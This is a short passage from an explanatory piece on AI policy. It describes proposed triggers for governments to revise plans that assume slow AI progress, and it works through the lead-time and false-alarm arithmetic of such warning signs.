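Sarma and colleagues also propose triggers for governments. They suggest that once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or does more than half of AI research, officials should revise any plan that assumes slow progress. Both signs would be easier to recognise than a point of no return, although only AI companies have the data needed to check the second.

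A trigger also has to go off early enough. If an international inspection system takes three years to set up and officials need four months to confirm the evidence, the trigger must come at least 40 months before the deadline. AI may still look harmless more than three years before it reaches the danger level, which makes it hard to persuade anyone to act.

An early trigger will also produce false alarms. If the deadline were really approaching in 5% of years, and the alarm went off in 80% of those years and 10% of the others, only about 30% of alarms would be genuine. That is still six times the original 5%, so the alarm would be well worth having. But governments would have to choose a first response cheap enough to carry out unnecessarily more than twice for every time it was needed.
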